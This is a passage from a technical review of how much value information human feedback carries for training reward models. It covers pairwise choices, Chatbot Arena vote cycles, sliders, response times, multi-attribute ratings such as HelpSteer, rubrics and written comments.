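Here Δ is the difference in value that the judge would see after considering everything relevant. The attention multiplier β, which can't be negative, determines how much of this difference affects the choice. The default η covers influences such as layout or the order of the items. At β = 0, the choice depends only on the default.

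The idea comes from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better decision against the cost of the information it needs. In the theory's standard form, β is one divided by the cost of information, so doubling the cost halves β. Xing uses the theory to motivate the general equation, and shows that the equation follows exactly from the theory only in a special case.

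In one invented pair of items, the values differ by 0.2 and the judge pays full attention (β = 1). In another, they differ by 4 but the judge barely notices (β = 0.05). The log odds of choosing the better item are 0.2 in both cases, so the judge chooses it 55% of the time. Xing calls the first kind of pair "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". With full attention, the judge would choose the better item in the hidden pair 98% of the time. Confusing the two kinds matters most for safety, because a harmful flaw may be the kind that takes a lot of effort to find.

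More votes don't resolve the ambiguity. Each pair yields one measurable quantity, its log odds, which depends on three unknowns. Xing proves that any set of true values can fit the data if the defaults are free to vary. Even with no defaults, any values that rank the more popular item higher can fit, given suitable attention multipliers. A larger reward model has the same problem, so the learner needs outside evidence about attention.

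### Information falls with the square of attention

When attention is low and there is no default, Xing's formula for the information in one choice becomes, in bits,

I ≈ 0.18 β² × (variance of Δ).

Halving attention therefore leaves a quarter of the information, and cutting attention to a tenth leaves a hundredth, though the choices may look just as varied.

The number of choices needed grows accordingly. Suppose a learner knows the size of the gap between two items and wants to know which is better, with at most a 5% chance of error. If people pick the better item 55% of the time, the learner needs at least 82 independent choices under Xing's bound. With half the attention, the learner needs at least 325.

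Xing's main theorem extends this to many possible sets of values. Let the learner start with M equally likely reward functions, and let d be the most that one choice can distinguish any two of them, measured in bits of relative entropy. After n choices,

probability of error ≥ 1 − (nd + 1) / log₂ M.

With about a million candidates (2²⁰) and d = 0.01, a learner needs at least 900 choices to be right half the time. Because d is proportional to the square of attention, halving attention raises this minimum to 3,600. The theorem holds even if the learner picks each question based on earlier answers. Careful selection helps only if it leads to more informative answers. It can therefore be better to collect fewer choices and give judges the time or tools to make them well.

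### A fit that reverses the true order

Attention that is equally low for every pair shrinks all the scores but keeps their order. Unequal attention can change the order. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges find it easy to see that B beats C, but hard to see how A differs from either. With one of the settings Xing mentions, and 100 comparisons of each pair, the expected results are:

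| Comparison | True gap | Attention multiplier | Wins for the better item |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60 |
| B against C | 1 | 2.0 | 88 |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60 |

In every pair, the majority prefers the better item. But when all pairs are compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks items by their total wins, and B has 128 (40 against A and 88 against C) while A has 120. The fitted scores are about 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C, so B ranks above A even though 60% of judges correctly preferred A. More comparisons in the same proportions would reduce the uncertainty in these scores without correcting the order.

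If scores explained every choice, the log odds of A over C would equal those of A over B plus those of B over C. Here that sum is 0.4 + 2.0 = 2.4, but the direct comparison gives 0.4, which suggests that scores don't explain every choice. Xing proves that Bradley-Terry scores can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if the log odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons.

### The test on Chatbot Arena

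Xing looked for such mismatches in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between the answers of two language models. The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing excluded ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 clear votes, leaving 15,001 votes on 74 pairs.

The analysis splits the log odds into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part that they can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured by weighted squares. Chance alone produces some cyclic part, so Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from a fitted Bradley-Terry model. The cyclic share averaged 2.5% in the simulations and rarely reached 4.2% (p = 0.008).

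The excess remained when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It was largest for coding questions, which may take the most attention to judge, and absent for mathematics. But the separate tests had little power, and the coding result was not significant. Counting ties as half a win for each side weakened the overall result to p = 0.06, and also including pairs with few votes made it insignificant.

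Xing is cautious about the cause because the votes combine many questions and many people, and pooling people with different tastes can also create cycles. The website, not the researcher, decided which models to compare. The test is therefore evidence that a single score per model doesn't describe these votes exactly, but it doesn't show that limited attention is the cause.

The mismatch is also very small. The best Bradley-Terry fit loses 0.0034 bits per comparison, or about 0.0013 after correcting for sampling noise. The scores seem good enough for ranking models by overall popularity.

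But a good fit can't rule out hidden flaws. If every judge favours concise answers and each answer gets its own fixed bonus for concision, Bradley-Terry scores will fit perfectly and still mix concision with quality. Annotators can also differ in their default choices. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of comparisons won by item A ranged from 53% to 70% across annotators.

### Ranking several items

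*Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) notes that each comparison carries little information and considers richer forms of feedback, including rankings and choosing the best of several items. There are k! = k × (k − 1) × … × 1 ways to order k items, so a ranking carries at most log₂(k!) bits. Choosing only the best item carries at most log₂ k bits.

| Items | Pairs the ranking settles | Most a ranking can carry (bits) | Per item (bits) |
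|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.58 | 1.15 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.91 | 1.38 |
| 10 | 45 | 21.79 | 2.18 |

Ranking four items settles six pairs but carries less than six bits, because some results follow from others. If A beats B and B beats C, A must rank above C.

The theoretical maximum soon becomes unrealistic as the number of items grows. Suppose a person forms one noisy impression of each item and sorts the items by those impressions. If the impressions have a reliability of 0.8, each carries 1.16 bits, as the previous section calculated, so a ranking of ten unrelated items can carry at most 11.6 bits, about half the theoretical maximum. A learner that treats the ranking's 45 pairs as independent choices will be overconfident, because one mistaken impression affects nine of them.

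Kaufmann and colleagues report agreement rates for an early language-model project in which people chose among four options. Researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. If the options were equally popular and disagreements were spread evenly over the other three, one researcher's choice carried 0.40 bits of information about another's, more than twice the 0.16 bits for a choice between two summaries. The researchers agreed with the paid labellers on only 38% or 46% of choices, depending on the task, which comes to 0.06 or 0.15 bits on the same assumptions. Offering four options instead of two raises the maximum from 1 bit to 2, but the paid labellers' choices still revealed little about what the researchers wanted.

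### Sliders for strength of preference

A slider between two items lets people show how much they prefer one of them. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues tested this with robots in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021). In their model, the slider's position is proportional to the difference in value until it reaches the end of the bar. Some people move the slider to the end for small differences and others only for large ones, so the learner estimates each person's scale along with their values.

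In a simulated driving task with ten features, the researchers compared the slider with a choice among three options: one item, the other, or about equal. After 20 well-chosen questions, the similarity between the learned and true weights (1 is a perfect match) was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 with the three options.

In two further studies, 18 and 14 people respectively taught a robot how to serve a drink. Learning from the slider gave better predictions of the same people's later answers, but those answers were also given on the slider, which may have favoured it. When people watched the robot's learned behaviour, their ratings did not differ significantly between the methods. They found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive.

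Noise may explain the modest benefit. In the simulations, Wilde and colleagues added errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 to a slider running from −1 to 1. For the human studies they used 0.35, based on pilot trials. If true preferences are spread evenly along the slider, an answer carries about 2.4 bits at the lower noise level but only 0.9 at the higher one. A plain choice at the higher noise level carries about 0.55 bits, so the slider still helps, but much less than you might expect from its 21 positions.

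### Response times

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better, so the time they take can show how strong a preference is without an extra question. A common model of this is drift-diffusion, in which evidence for one option or the other builds up over time, with random fluctuations, until it reaches a threshold. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses a version that starts at zero, drifts at a rate equal to the difference in value, and stops at ½ for one option or −½ for the other. The resulting choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the average stopping point equals the drift rate times the average time:

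r₁ − r₀ = [P(option 1) − ½] / (average time).

Response times help most when choices are too predictable to be informative. With a gap of 4, the person picks the better item 98% of the time, and with a gap of 8, almost always. A handful of choices would hardly distinguish the two gaps, but the average response time is half as long with the larger one. The paper also proves that a reward model shown only a few of a new person's choices can't always adapt to that person's values, and that adding response times removes this obstacle under the paper's assumptions.

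*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) found that, for image preferences, a learner using response times clearly outperformed one using only choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) cites evidence that response times often correlate with the differences in value that models infer from choices alone. The slow reversals in the kidney study fit this pattern.

Xing measured the gain in bits, using data from an earlier experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice carried 0.33 bits about the gap's direction and size together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, adding roughly a tenth to the information in the choice. Average response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gaps.

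The participants' sensitivity to the same gap varied sixfold, which shows how much a learner can lose by assuming that everyone is equally attentive. One extra second spent looking at a bar went with about as large a shift in their choices as one step of real difference, though Xing points out that people may look longer at a bar because they are already leaning towards it.

Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish pairs that are close in value from pairs whose difference the annotator can't see. The experiment doesn't test this, because every difference between the bars was visible. An annotator who misses a flaw may hesitate as if the answers were equally good, or choose quickly because one sounds more confident. With long chatbot answers, much of the recorded time will also be reading time, which a learner would have to separate from decision time.

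## Rating several attributes at once

Multi-attribute feedback asks people to score several named qualities of one item separately, such as correctness, clarity and length. A choice between two chatbot answers doesn't show, for example, whether the person liked the chosen answer's accuracy but only tolerated its length. The extra scores provide more bits, but fewer than one would expect from the number of scores.

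### Many rough judgments instead of one fine one

In the 1950s psychologists also ran identification experiments with stimuli that differed in several ways at once. In one, people identified the position of a dot in a square, which takes a horizontal and a vertical judgment. People convey about 3.25 bits when judging a position along a single line, so two such judgments should convey 6.5 bits, but in this experiment they conveyed 4.6.

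| What people judged | Attributes | Sum of the separate limits (bits) | Measured limit (bits) | Bits per attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a dot in a square | 2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Pitch and loudness | 2 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 1.55 |
| Saltiness and sweetness | 2 | about 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Six properties of a sound, five values each | 6 | 13.9 at most | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Eight properties of a sound, two values each | 8 | 8 at most | 6.9 | 0.86 |

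Pollack and Ficks ran both experiments with many properties. In the first, they varied a sound's pitch, loudness, duration, direction, rate of interruption and the fraction of the time it was on. That made 15,625 different sounds, and listeners rated all six properties of each one they heard. Their ratings conveyed about 7.2 bits, as much information as identifying about 150 sounds without error. That is 1.2 bits per property, equivalent to only 2.3 levels, while people can identify about five levels of pitch or loudness when nothing else varies.

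People judge each attribute less precisely when they judge more of them at once. An annotator rating six attributes on a form may distinguish only two or three levels on each. Yes-or-no questions lose less information, because people can distinguish only about two levels per attribute anyway. Listeners judging eight two-valued properties conveyed 86% of the possible information.

### What correlation costs

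Pollack and Ficks varied each property independently, but a chatbot answer that is good in one way tends to be good in others. Let V be a person's opinion of an answer on two attributes, and R₁ and R₂ the scores they give. If the errors in the two scores are independent,

I(V;R₁,R₂) = I(V;R₁) + I(V;R₂) − I(R₁;R₂).

The last term is the information the scores share, which the first two terms count twice. For roughly normal scores with correlation r, it equals −½ log₂(1 − r²).

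Take correctness and clarity, and suppose that each score has a reliability of 0.8 and so carries 1.16 bits on its own.

| Correlation between the two scores | Both scores together (bits) | Added by the second score (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.32 | 1.16 |
| 0.3 | 2.25 | 1.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.11 | 0.95 |
| 0.7 | 1.84 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

Moderate correlations between attributes reduce the total information only slightly. At 0.8, the highest correlation possible here with independent errors, the two attributes are the same quality, but the second score still adds 0.42 bits because averaging the two scores reduces the noise. Eriksen found a similar benefit in the laboratory. When the size, brightness and hue of an object all changed together, people conveyed 4.1 bits about which object they saw, compared with an average of about 2.7 when only one of the three changed.

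### Correlations in the HelpSteer datasets

Researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA have published several datasets of human judgments on chatbot answers. For *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), about 200 people scored 37,120 answers from 0 to 4 on five attributes: overall helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity (how much expertise the answer reflects) and verbosity (how much detail it includes). For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 people scored 21,362 answers from stronger models in the same way, with at least three people scoring each answer.

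The table gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness. It also shows how closely annotators agreed in HelpSteer2, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The bits in brackets are calculated by treating kappa as the share of variance that annotators have in common.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement at first (bits per score) | Agreement in the final data (bits per score) |
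|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1 | 1 | 0.47 (0.45) | 0.79 (1.13) |
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.47 (0.46) | 0.79 (1.14) |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.43 (0.40) |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.29 (0.25) | 0.43 (0.40) |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.34 (0.30) | 0.55 (0.57) |

Agreement rose partly because the researchers clarified the guidelines, and partly because they and their contractor discarded about half of the annotations, often because the ratings differed from other annotators'. The first column of bits is therefore a better estimate of the information in an ordinary annotator's ratings. Its five figures add up to 1.6 bits, but correctness largely repeats helpfulness, so the true total is probably closer to one bit, which is still about twice what the helpfulness score carries alone.

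In HelpSteer, correctness alone accounts for 72.7% of the variance in helpfulness, and all four attributes together account for 73.0%. The other three scores therefore hardly improve a prediction of helpfulness that already uses correctness.

Complexity and verbosity ratings overlap least with helpfulness ratings, but they mostly describe the answer rather than what the person values. A learner can count words without a human rating. A verbosity score of 3 contains value information only if it also reveals whether the person wanted that much detail.

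### The halo effect

Scores can also resemble each other because of the halo effect, in which a person's overall impression influences their judgments of separate qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to a 1920 paper by the psychologist Edward Thorndike.

Ito and Kashima (2024), in *Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment*, measured the effect by having paid online workers rate 50 restaurant reviews and 36 personal profiles from 1 to 5 for coherence, organisation, writing style, readability and overall quality. In one condition, workers scored one criterion per task, and the researchers published the tasks for different criteria on different days. In the other, workers scored all five criteria at once. More than 500 people took part for each kind of text.

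When people gave all five scores together, the averages barely changed, but the variance among one person's five scores for the same text fell from 0.54 to 0.34 for reviews and from 0.56 to 0.40 for profiles. Day-to-day changes in a person's mood or standards may explain some of this drop, since they would spread out scores given on different days.

A simple model shows how a halo loses information. Suppose two attributes are unrelated and each score would have a reliability of 0.8 without a halo, but the annotator's overall impression pulls both scores halfway towards their average. This halves the gap between the scores but leaves the noise the same size, so the two scores together carry 1.66 bits instead of 2.32. All of the lost information is about how the two attributes differ.

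Ito and Kashima partly corrected for this distortion with a statistical model that includes each worker's overall impression of each text. With ratings from ten workers, the model's estimates of the reviews' general quality correlated 0.60 with the averages from the separate tasks, compared with 0.31 for a model that ignored impressions. For profiles, the correlation rose from 0.74 to 0.82. The results for individual criteria were less consistent.

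High correlations alone don't prove a halo, because good writers often do several things well. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) therefore removed the part of each essay score that the essay's general quality, the criterion's difficulty and the rater's strictness could explain, then measured how strongly the remainders correlated. This correlation still depends heavily on which raters are included. For the same trained human raters, it ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when they were analysed alone and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis also included AI judges. Asking six AI judges about each criterion separately roughly halved their halo, from a median of 0.31 to 0.16.

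The HelpSteer2 figures are also weak evidence that helpfulness and correctness scores share errors. At the final level of agreement, an average of three annotators' scores would have a reliability of about 0.92. If the errors were independent, the two attributes could correlate at no more than about 0.92, even if they were the same quality, but they correlate at 0.94. This need not be a halo effect, because an annotator who misses a factual mistake will overrate both. Whatever the cause of the shared errors, a learner that treats the two scores as independent evidence will be overconfident.

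Scoring each attribute separately reduces the halo but means reading the answer several times, which the section on information per minute weighs.

### Turning scores, marks and checklists into a reward

Developers have to combine the attributes into a single reward. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model with five outputs, one per attribute, by minimising the squared difference between its predictions and the human scores. They then used a weighted sum of the outputs as the reward. Another method, SteerLM, trains the chatbot to write answers that match scores requested by whoever runs it, such as 4 for helpfulness and 2 for verbosity.

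Annotators can also give span-level feedback by marking the words or sentences that are wrong, as the translators described earlier did. A developer can train a model to predict these marks, then subtract a penalty wherever the model predicts a mark. The penalties indicate which part of an answer the system should change.

Marking the sentences that contain errors can convey more bits than scoring the whole answer. If an answer has ten sentences, each with an independent 10% chance of containing an error, marking them all correctly conveys 4.7 bits. But people overlook errors, and an annotator who finds half of them and never marks a correct sentence conveys 1.9 bits.

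A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, often phrased as yes-or-no items like a checklist. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give this formula for the reward:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Here cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. If three criteria have weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, an answer that meets the first and third gets 1.3/2.0 = 0.65. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses a similar sum that also allows graded scores.

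Adding up the ratings discards information. Seven independent yes-or-no ratings at even odds carry 7 bits, but the number of yeses carries only 2.45 bits, because the total doesn't show which criteria the response failed. A learner that keeps the ratings separate avoids this loss.

In most rubric-based training, an AI model rather than a person checks responses against the criteria. The human value information then has to come from the choice of criteria and their weights, and one person may supply all of it by writing the list once.

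### One overall score or several

Training on more attributes doesn't always produce a better reward model. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model on all five HelpSteer2 attributes and another on helpfulness alone. RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks, tests how often a model scores the better of two answers higher. The five-attribute model reached 92.4% and the helpfulness model 93.0%. This fits the correlations, since the test concerns overall quality and the other four scores add little information about it.

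The next dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), moved from attribute scores to comparisons. Annotators chose the better of two answers, rated the difference on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better", and explained their choice in a sentence or two. The published data contain 40,476 comparisons.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, obtained better results from yes-or-no items. They started with comments that people had written about individual answers:

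1. A language model turned each comment into items such as "code readability: no", quoting the words in the comment that supported each one.
2. The researchers kept an item only if every other annotator of the same answer had made a similar point. This cut about 1.2 million items to 100,000, or about 33,000 after merging those with the same meaning.
3. They trained a reward model to predict yes or no, given a question, an answer and an item.

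The item-based model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench, which both mostly test correctness. A Bradley-Terry model trained on overall preferences between the same answers scored 78.5% and 68.9%, respectively.

Part of this lead came from the researchers choosing the most suitable item for each category of question. When they used "accuracy of information" for every category, the scores fell to 81.9% and 70.9%. The item-based model still led, but its lead on JudgeBench shrank from 7 points to 2.

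In another test, on 487 pairs of answers in which only one answer met a specific criterion, such as not repeating itself, the item-based model picked that answer 91.6% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model picked it 89.5% of the time without being given the criterion. An answer that fails on one point is usually worse overall, so overall preferences already carry much of the information that separate items would.

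The filter in the second step removes misreadings and also anything that only one annotator cared about, so the remaining items contain little information about how people differ.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations in which judgments about features of a situation generally taught robots and cars better than ratings or comparisons of whole behaviours. But a computer generated all the feedback from the true reward, and it rounded its ratings to a ten-point scale while giving exact values for the features. This gave the feature judgments an advantage they would not have with human judges.

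### Rubrics written by people and by models

Gunjal and colleagues tested how much it matters who writes the criteria. They trained a small language model on about 3,500 medical conversations, using a larger model to score its answers from 1 to 10. They varied only the information given to the scoring model, then tested the trained models on 1,000 other conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark that grades answers against criteria written by physicians.

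| What the scoring model consulted | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model that had seen a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

The model-written rubric in the third row contained no new human judgments about these conversations, yet it raised the score by 8.1 points. By the data processing inequality, the rubric can't have added value information that the model writing it lacked. It presumably helped the scoring model use information about good medical answers that one of the two models already had. The physicians' criteria raised the score by only another 2.8 points. A higher score with a rubric is therefore poor evidence that people have conveyed more value information.

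The test also favours rubrics because HealthBench uses them. On multiple-choice science questions, the relative gain over a plain score was at most 7%, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench. A fixed list of general criteria, such as being concise and correct, did worse than criteria written for each question.

*Autorubric* (2026) used expert-checked lists averaging 7.4 yes-or-no criteria for each of 402 prompts. Training on these lists raised the average score on 81 held-out prompts from 0.756 to 0.795, and the number of answers that met every criterion from 21 to 30. The researchers chose the best stage of training using the same 81 prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat inflated. They did not compare the method with a single overall score.

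People still seem to make corrections when they revise a model's list. In *RUBAS* (2026), which covers the safety of AI agents, human-revised rubrics for 200 tasks were generally stricter than those written by three AI models. However, scores from the closest model's rubrics differed from scores from the human-revised rubrics by 0.115 on average, about as much as they varied when the same model wrote its rubrics again (0.120).

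*Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) instead starts from human choices between two outputs. A model proposes criteria to explain each choice, and a separate check refines or discards any that fail to reproduce it. The resulting list may be easier to read and apply than the raw choices. But each choice supplied at most one bit, so even a page of criteria inferred from it contains no more human value information than that, and any further detail comes from the model.

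### The weights between attributes

Attribute scores leave out how much the person cares about each attribute. Suppose someone gives answer A 4 for correctness and 2 for brevity, and gives answer B 3 and 4. If correctness has weight w and brevity 1 − w, the totals are

A = 4w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 2w, and B = 3w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − w.

A is better only if w is above ⅔. Even perfectly accurate scores would not settle which answer the person prefers.

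Developers often choose the weights themselves. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues used 0.65 for helpfulness, 0.8 for correctness and 0.45 for coherence, because these values best separated good answers from bad ones on RewardBench. Complexity and verbosity got no weight, so none of the information in those scores reached the reward.

Gunjal and colleagues set their weights by hand, giving 1.0 to an essential criterion, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall. An answer that meets four optional criteria but misses an essential one therefore scores higher than an answer that meets the essential one but misses all four optional ones. They found that adding up fixed weights could be brittle, and got better results overall by letting the scoring model read the whole list and weigh the criteria itself. That method hides the trade-offs inside the model, and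 no one is asked what they should be.

Some researchers tell annotators how much weight to give each attribute. In *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), workers compared answers using a stated balance between helpfulness and a suitable level of detail. Their choices show how well people can apply priorities they are given, but provide little information about what the workers themselves value.

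To learn a person's own weights, a developer has to ask about cases where the attributes conflict. In the example above, a learner that considers every w from 0 to 1 equally likely gets 0.92 bits about w from one error-free choice between A and B. If the person chooses B, w is below ⅔. A pair that divided the range in half would give a full bit. The kidney and driving experiments in the previous section estimated weights in much the same way, but from real, noisy choices.

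Collecting an overall score alongside the attribute ratings can also help, because a learner can calculate which attribute weights best reproduce that score. This works poorly when the attributes nearly always rise and fall together, because many different weights then fit equally well. The weights may also depend on the question. Someone who wants a short answer about a train time may want a long one about a diagnosis.

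## Feedback in words

Language feedback is a judgment, correction or rule in ordinary words. For example, someone can write that they want short answers about train times and long ones about diagnoses. Language feedback has no fixed list of possible responses, so the entropy of the language, rather than the number of options, sets the useful limit on how much information it can carry. That limit is far higher than a rating scale's.

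### How much information English carries

Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) is the source of the classic estimate of how much information English text carries. If all 26 letters were equally common and unrelated, each would carry 4.70 bits. Allowing for letter frequencies lowers this to 4.14 bits, and allowing for word frequencies lowers it to 2.62.

Longer patterns make English even more predictable. No tables of them existed, so Shannon used a person as the predictor. The person saw the start of an unfamiliar passage and guessed the next letter or space until the guess was right, and Shannon recorded the number of guesses. When the person knew the previous 100 letters, the first guess was right for 80 letters out of 100.

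Shannon pointed out that the list of guess counts contains the same information as the passage, because an identical twin of the guesser, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the text from it. Most entries are 1, so the list's entropy is low. Shannon concluded that ordinary literary English carries about one bit per letter. *The Entropy of English Using PPM-Based Models* (Teahan and Cleary, 1996) gives Shannon's bounds as 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, and cites a later estimate of at most 1.25.

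In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues compared speech in 17 languages. A syllable carries 5 to 8 bits depending on the language, according to *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a summary by CNRS, the French national research organisation. Speaking rates also vary, but all the languages convey about 39 bits per second. Shannon's estimate would give only about 11 bits per second for English at 150 words a minute. The difference is mainly that Coupé's measure takes much less of the preceding context into account, so even the raw rate depends on how much the listener can already predict.

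### What a comment adds about values

A comment can't carry more value information than the entropy of its text, and it usually carries much less. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader who comments that a summary is mostly accurate but leaves out the main character's motivation. A learner that has both the book and the summary could find the omission by itself. It could less easily learn that this reader minds the omission, and only that is value information. If the reader was equally likely to write "leaves out", "omits", "skips" or "doesn't mention", the choice of wording adds two bits of entropy but no information about what the reader wants.

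Other comments are easy to predict. Nearly everyone dislikes invented facts, so a complaint about one confirms what the learner already assumed. A learner that misunderstands a comment loses some of the information in it or draws the wrong conclusion.

A workable measure has to ignore the wording and look at what the learner can now predict. Let D stand for the judgments a person would make on a fixed set of future cases, such as which answer they would prefer in each of 200 pairs. The value of a particular comment w is then

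H(D) − H(D | w),

the fall in the learner's uncertainty about all those judgments together. (A comment that corrects a confident mistake can make this negative, like the unexpected "no" in the first section, so an average over possible comments is safer.) Adding up the uncertainty case by case would count the same information many times, because the cases are related. The result also depends on the set of cases. A comment about medicines is worth nothing on a test made up entirely of poems.

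Researchers can express the same quantity as the number of comparisons that would reduce the learner's uncertainty as much as one comment does.

### One rule in place of many comparisons

The rule "never give a dose without asking the patient's age" has 50 characters, or roughly 50 bits of text at about one bit per character. Suppose the test cases cover 30 medicines, and for each one the learner must predict whether the person would prefer an answer that asks for the age first or one that gives a dose straight away.

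The value of the rule depends on what the learner assumed beforehand. The last column uses 0.36 bits per comparison, the earlier estimate for annotators who agree with each other 73% of the time.

| What the learner assumes before the rule | Uncertainty the rule removes (bits) | Comparisons needed if people make no errors | Comparisons needed at 0.36 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each medicine is a separate question, at even odds | 30 | 30 | at least 84 |
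| One of 16 equally likely policies applies, such as "ask only about children's medicines" | 4 | at least 4 | at least 12 |
| The person wants the question either for every medicine or for none, at even odds | 1 | 1 | at least 3 |

The same nine words are worth 30 bits to one learner and a single bit to another. A rule has its greatest advantage over comparisons when the learner would not have generalised from examples on its own. (How much a trained model already knows about what people want is a matter for a later section.)

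A person who gives feedback in words can also choose its subject. If one pair of answers in 500 involves a dose, collecting 30 such pairs takes about 15,000 comparisons, whereas someone writing a comment can bring up doses straight away.

Xu and colleagues formalise the advantage of richer feedback. In their model, the learner has a set of hypotheses about what counts as a good answer, receives a comment after each attempt, and can check which hypotheses the comment contradicts. Their transfer eluder dimension is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the reward for each new attempt is still uncertain after the feedback on all the earlier ones.

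They apply it to a hidden solution with L steps, each with S possibilities. The table uses S = 10 and L = 5, so there are 100,000 possible solutions. The last column gives the information in the feedback on a first random guess.

| Feedback on an attempt | Order of the measure | With S = 10, L = 5 | Information from the first guess (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | Sᴸ | 100,000 | 0.0002 |
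| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 | 0.52 |
| What that step should have been | L | 5 | 3.69 |
| The full correct solution | 1 | 1 | 16.6 |

Naming the first wrong step takes a single digit and turns a hopeless search into a short one. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), which trains language models on written critiques, uses this framework to argue that critiques let a learner tell hypotheses apart much faster than scores do. The general guarantee is only that, under suitable assumptions, learning from such feedback is no harder than learning from rewards. The true hypothesis must be among those the learner considers, and on average it must fit the comments at least as well as any other. A human commenter with a consistent blind spot violates the second condition.

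### An early experiment with human comments

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, collected comments and comparisons from the same people on the same material, 5,000 posts from the website Reddit. For each post:

1. A language model wrote three summaries.
2. An annotator chose the better of two of them, and wrote a comment on the most important shortcoming of the third. The annotator also wrote an ideal summary.
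3. The model wrote five revisions of the third summary, using the comment. A language model then picked the revision that seemed to follow the comment best.
4. The researchers trained another model, GPT-3, to produce the chosen revisions directly from the posts.

The comments averaged 20.4 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At about four characters per token, each comment contains roughly 50 to 100 bits of text. Annotators agreed on 70% of the comparisons in a small sample, which implies about 0.31 bits per comparison if errors were evenly spread. If every bit of a comment were value information, one comment would carry well over a hundred times as much as one comparison.

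The results don't suggest anything like that. Evaluators compared the trained models' summaries of 698 new posts with summaries that people had written:

| Method, with 5,000 posts | Share preferred to the human summary |
|---|---|
| The original summarising model, without further training | 22.5% |
| GPT-3 trained on the model's unrevised summaries | 27.3% |
| GPT-3 trained on human summaries | 28.9% |
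| GPT-3 trained on revisions that used the comments | 31.3% |
| The same, with a reward model trained on comparisons picking the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

The second row used no human feedback, so the comments account for about four percentage points of the improvement, with a standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. A reward model trained on the comparisons did better than all the models in the first four rows when it picked the best of 64 summaries from the original model. That method also had 64 chances to write a good summary, so its success doesn't show that comparisons carried more information than comments. The best result, from a separate evaluation, combined both kinds of feedback, which suggests that each supplied something the other lacked.

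Most comments were about the same kind of flaw, which helps explain why so few of the bits in them had an effect. Missing content accounted for 77% of comments, accuracy for 16%, coherence for 5% and something else for 2%. The category of a complaint therefore carries only 1.04 bits on average, and any further information has to come from the details.

The researchers also checked how often a revision dealt with the comment's main point. It did so 49.6% of the time when the model had the comment, and choosing the best of five revisions raised the rate to 57.4%. Even without the comment, when the researchers simply told the model to improve the summary, the revision dealt with that point 30.8% of the time.

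Models of that period followed instructions poorly. When Scheurer and colleagues asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest version of GPT-3 produced exactly the right sentence 38.5% of the time, and the smaller versions at most 8.2%. Current models would lose much less of the information in a comment. The style of the comments also matters. In the team's earlier work, the researchers wrote the comments themselves, often stating what the revision should include, and 100 comments were enough to beat the original model. With 100 of the more varied comments from hired annotators, the method did worse than the original model.

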